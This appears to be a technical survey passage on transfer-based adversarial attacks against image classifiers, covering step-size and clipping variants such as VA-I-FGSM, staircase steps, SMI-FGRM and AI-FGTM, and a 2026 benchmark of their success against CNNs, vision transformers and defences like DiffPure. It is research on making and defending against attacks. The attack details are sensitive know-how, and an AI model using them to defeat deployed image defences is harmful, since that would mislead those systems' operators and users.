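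VA-I-FGSM lets the image leave the ball during the attack and clips it only after the last iteration. It also takes larger steps, called virtual steps. Zhang, Kuang and colleagues proposed it in *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Virtual Step and Auxiliary Gradients* (2022) because they thought small steps and repeated clipping trap an attack in a poor local maximum.

Each iteration takes one sign step away from the true label and further sign steps towards a few randomly chosen wrong labels. The steps towards wrong labels use "auxiliary gradients", which are meant to lead the image through several wrong classes. On the 0–255 scale, Zhang, Kuang and colleagues use 20 iterations with steps of about 1.8 and three auxiliary labels, so a pixel can move by about 7 per iteration. If all 80 steps moved a pixel in the same direction, its perturbation would be about 143 before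 the final clip, nearly nine times the bound of 16.

The final clip discards all of this excess, and no later step can adjust for the change. Until then, the unclipped image works like the running sum in PI-FGSM, except that the attacker feeds it to the model and so computes gradients at images outside the epsilon ball.

With images made on Inception v3, the success rate against Xception, another normally trained network, rose from 13.8% for I-FGSM to 41.6%. The late clip doesn't explain all of this gain. Zhang, Kuang and colleagues tested the two changes separately in a version of the attack that also smooths the gradient. With larger steps but no auxiliary gradients, transfer rose for a while and then levelled off below that of the full method. Auxiliary gradients with ordinary steps also transferred less well than the full method.

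Larger perturbations may explain part of the gain. Even if all 80 signs were independent coin tosses, about 31% of pixels would end at the bound, compared with almost none for I-FGSM with 20 steps of $\epsilon/20$. Zhang, Kuang and colleagues describe their perturbations as slightly more visible.

The late clip also lowers the success rate with some surrogates. With gradient smoothing and Inception-ResNet v2 as the surrogate, white-box success fell from 96.9% to 78.8%. With several surrogates, success against JPEG compression fell from 57.8% to 48.5%.

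### Making up for the valid pixel range

Another method compensates for what a clip removes, but the clip in question is the one to the valid pixel range. Rauber and Bethge (2020), in *Fast Differentiable Clipping-Aware Normalization and Rescaling*, start from a perturbation whose direction is fixed and look for the multiple $\eta$ that gives it the desired length after clipping:

$$\|\mathrm{clip}(x+\eta\,\delta)-x\|_p = \epsilon .$$

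If two pixels have clean values 250 and 100 and receive equal upward perturbations with a desired L2 length of 20, each would rise by 14.1 without clipping. The first can rise by only 5 before reaching 255, so the actual length is 15. Raising $\eta$ until the second pixel rises by 19.4 restores the length to 20, since $5^2 + 19.4^2 \approx 20^2$.

Rauber and Bethge compute $\eta$ directly. As $\eta$ grows, more pixels reach their limits, and between the values of $\eta$ where this happens, the $p$-th power of the clipped length is linear in $\eta^p$. They sort these values, find the interval in which the clipped perturbation reaches the desired length, and solve for $\eta$ there. This is faster than the binary search it replaces, and gradients can pass through it during training.

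Here the bright pixel's lost change goes to another pixel, in the direction that pixel was already moving. This is possible because the L2 norm limits the combined change across all pixels. The method covers every finite $p$ but not the L-infinity norm, which limits each pixel's change separately.

### Steps that reflect gradient size

Sign steps discard gradient size, and the staircase method of Zhang and colleagues restores some of that information. It sorts the pixels by gradient size into $K$ equal groups and multiplies their sign steps by $1/K, 3/K, \dots, (2K-1)/K$, from the smallest gradients to the largest, so the average multiplier is 1. With $K = 4$ and an ordinary step of 1.6, the four groups move by 0.4, 1.2, 2.0 and 2.8.

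This creates an excess where I-FGSM has none. If a pixel stays in the top group and keeps its sign for ten iterations, its steps total 28, and the clip to 16 removes 12. A pixel that stays in the bottom group moves by only 4. Zhang and colleagues argue that the steps add up to $\epsilon$ on average, but they assume that each pixel's weight is drawn independently at random at every iteration. In a real attack, a pixel's gradient may well stay large for several iterations.

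The main evidence offered for the staircase step is that it follows the gradient more closely than the sign step does. At the first iteration, with $K = 64$, the average cosine similarity to the surrogate's gradient was 0.84 for the staircase step and 0.64 for the sign step. Similarity to the victim's gradient also rose, by 37.8% on average.

The plain sign step is optimal for a linear loss, so matching the gradient more closely isn't an advantage in itself. The staircase's benefit for transfer may come from moving pixels with tiny gradients less. The signs of those gradients are probably the least likely to agree between models, and a smaller move reduces the harm from a wrong sign.

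Redistribution and the staircase can also work together. In targeted attacks with three normally trained surrogates, the staircase raised average success on a fourth model from 0.8% to 2.8% for I-FGSM and from 14.4% to 19.8% for PI-FGSM. On four defences, it raised the success of an attack with random transformations and gradient smoothing from 18.9% to 38.5%. When that attack also included PIM++, the staircase raised success only from 66.3% to 68.5%.

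Han, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Sampling-based Fast Gradient Rescaling Method for Highly Transferable Adversarial Attacks*, replace the groups with a smooth formula:

$$\mathrm{rescale}(g_i) = c\,\mathrm{sign}(g_i)\,\sigma\!\left(\frac{\log_2|g_i|-m}{s}\right), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}} .$$

Here $m$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of $\log_2|g|$ over the image. With $c = 2$, a pixel whose $\log_2|g|$ equals $m$ takes an ordinary step, and a pixel two standard deviations above it takes a step 1.76 times as long.

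Han and colleagues illustrate the formula with a gradient of $(0.8, 10^{-8})$, which the sign function turns into (1, 1) and rescaling turns into (1.46, 0.54). The example is less convincing than it looks, because with only two values the larger is always one standard deviation above the mean and the smaller is one below, so (0.8, 0.7) also gives (1.46, 0.54). The formula is more informative in a full image, where the result for each pixel depends on how its gradient compares with all the others.

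The published algorithm has no clip. Its ordinary step is $\epsilon/T$, but rescaling with $c = 2$ can nearly double that, so a pixel whose gradient stays large could end almost $2\epsilon$ from its clean value. An attacker therefore has to add the clip to stay within the bound.

The full attack, SMI-FGRM, also uses momentum and averages gradients over several nearby images, each sampled randomly around the previous one. Using adversarial images generated on Inception v3, it fooled Inception v4 82.0% of the time, compared with 44.3% for MI-FGSM. This comparison doesn't separate the effect of rescaling from that of sampling.

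A third attack of this kind applies tanh to the step rather than to the perturbation. *Making Adversarial Examples More Transferable and Indistinguishable* (2020) describes AI-FGTM, which replaces the sign of the accumulated gradient with its tanh and gradually increases the step size. In the first three of ten iterations, many accumulated gradients lie between −0.5 and 0.5. The sign function would turn them all into full steps, making the perturbation larger and easier to see. AI-FGTM moves those pixels less, and still projects the image onto the ball.

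### The 2026 benchmark

Wang and colleagues ran most of these attacks under the same conditions in February 2026. They made untargeted adversarial images on a ResNet-50 with $\epsilon = 16/255$ and ten iterations, and tested them on 13 models and defences, including the ResNet-50 itself. Four of the models (ViT, PiT, Visformer and Swin) are vision transformers or related designs, which process an image as a set of patches.

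The table gives their average over all 13, the average without the surrogate, and the results for two victims. DiffPure is a defence that adds noise to the image, then uses a diffusion model to remove the noise and some of the perturbation.

| Attack | Main change from I-FGSM | All 13 | Without surrogate | DiffPure | Swin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | None | 27.7% | 21.7% | 8.7% | 15.7% |
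| Staircase | Step reflects gradient size | 31.4% | 25.7% | 9.9% | 20.4% |
| VA-I-FGSM | Clip at the end, auxiliary gradients | 32.3% | 26.7% | 9.9% | 17.7% |
| AI-FGTM | Tanh of accumulated gradient | 36.3% | 31.0% | 11.9% | 25.8% |
| MI-FGSM | Momentum | 38.3% | 33.1% | 13.3% | 28.1% |
| Translation-invariant | Momentum, smoothed gradient | 38.8% | 33.9% | 32.3% | 19.0% |
| PI-FGSM | Larger step, redistribution | 44.7% | 40.2% | 38.3% | 20.6% |
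| SMI-FGRM | Momentum, rescaling, sampling | 53.9% | 50.1% | 23.9% | 48.9% |
| MEF | Search for flat maxima | 77.5% | 75.7% | 44.3% | 88.3% |
| OPS | Random transformations and perturbations | 91.2% | 90.4% | 88.9% | 96.3% |

MEF and OPS have the two highest scores, for reasons that have little to do with the bound. MEF searches for regions where the loss stays high at nearby images too, and OPS combines many transformed and perturbed versions of the surrogate's input. Both change where the attacker measures the gradient, which evidently affects transfer far more than what happens to the excess.

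Most of SMI-FGRM's gain probably comes from the same kind of change. VMI-FGSM, which corrects each gradient with others sampled nearby but keeps the ordinary sign step, averages 52.7% in the benchmark, only 1.2 points below SMI-FGRM. The staircase method, which restores gradient size without sampling, is only 3.7 points above I-FGSM.

The virtual step helps more on some architectures than others. VA-I-FGSM beats I-FGSM by 16.7 points on VGG-16 and 12.8 on MobileNet v2, both convolutional networks, but by at most 2.1 on any of the four transformer-type models. The original experiments didn't include transformers, so they couldn't show this difference.

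Attacks that run for the same number of iterations can require different amounts of computation. I-FGSM, MI-FGSM and PI-FGSM compute one gradient per iteration, VA-I-FGSM computes one more for each auxiliary label, and attacks that use sampling compute several. Wang and colleagues ask researchers to report how much computation an attack uses. PI-FGSM has the highest average among the attacks in the table that compute only one gradient per iteration, so redistribution improves results with little extra computation, although PI-FGSM is far from the strongest attack overall.

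They also warn against comparing attacks from different categories, since an attacker can often combine them. The translation-invariant attack and OPS are input transformations, which the benchmark runs on top of MI-FGSM. The right baseline for the translation-invariant attack is therefore MI-FGSM rather than PI-FGSM, which has no momentum. Some columns are also of little use for judging any of these methods. On the adversarially trained model, for example, all the attacks in the table up to and including PI-FGSM score between 39.7% and 42.1%, probably because most of those errors also occur on clean images.

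### Where smooth noise helps

PI-FGSM performs very unevenly. Of the 27 gradient-based attacks in the benchmark, it ranks fifth on DiffPure and 23rd on Swin. It scores 25.0 points higher than MI-FGSM on DiffPure but 7.5 points lower on Swin.

The translation-invariant attack has a similar profile, although it smooths the gradient and never uses overflow. The table shows how much each attack gains or loses relative to MI-FGSM:

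| Victim | PI-FGSM | Translation-invariant |
|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | +25.0 | +19.0 |
| HGD denoiser | +17.4 | +7.5 |
| Randomised smoothing | +7.6 | +5.1 |
| Inception v3 | +20.5 | +1.5 |
| VGG-16 | +17.0 | 0.0 |
| ViT | +1.8 | +0.8 |
| PiT | −5.6 | −6.0 |
| Swin | −7.5 | −9.1 |

Across all 12 victims, the two sets of differences have a correlation of 0.78, or 0.69 without DiffPure. The simplest explanation is that both attacks make smoother noise, which should survive denoising and added random noise better than changes that vary from pixel to pixel.

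The experiments of Zhang, Kuang and colleagues fit this explanation. With images made on a ResNet-152, smoothing the gradient raised the success rate of I-FGSM from 14.3% to 19.3% against JPEG compression, which removes fine detail more readily than gradual changes. Smoothing lowered the success rate from 25.4% to 20.9% against a normally trained Inception v3.

Smoothness explains less on ordinary convolutional networks, as in the earlier experiments with low-frequency noise. PI-FGSM gains 17.0 points on VGG-16 and 20.5 on Inception v3, where the translation-invariant attack gains almost nothing. These gains could come from the larger step, larger perturbations or the redistribution itself, and the benchmark doesn't vary them separately.

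Both attacks do slightly better than MI-FGSM on ViT, so their losses on Swin and PiT don't show that transformers in general resist smooth noise. An attack can also do well against DiffPure without doing worse on Swin. PGN, another attack in the benchmark that searches for flat maxima, succeeds on 44.5% of images against DiffPure and 73.6% against Swin.
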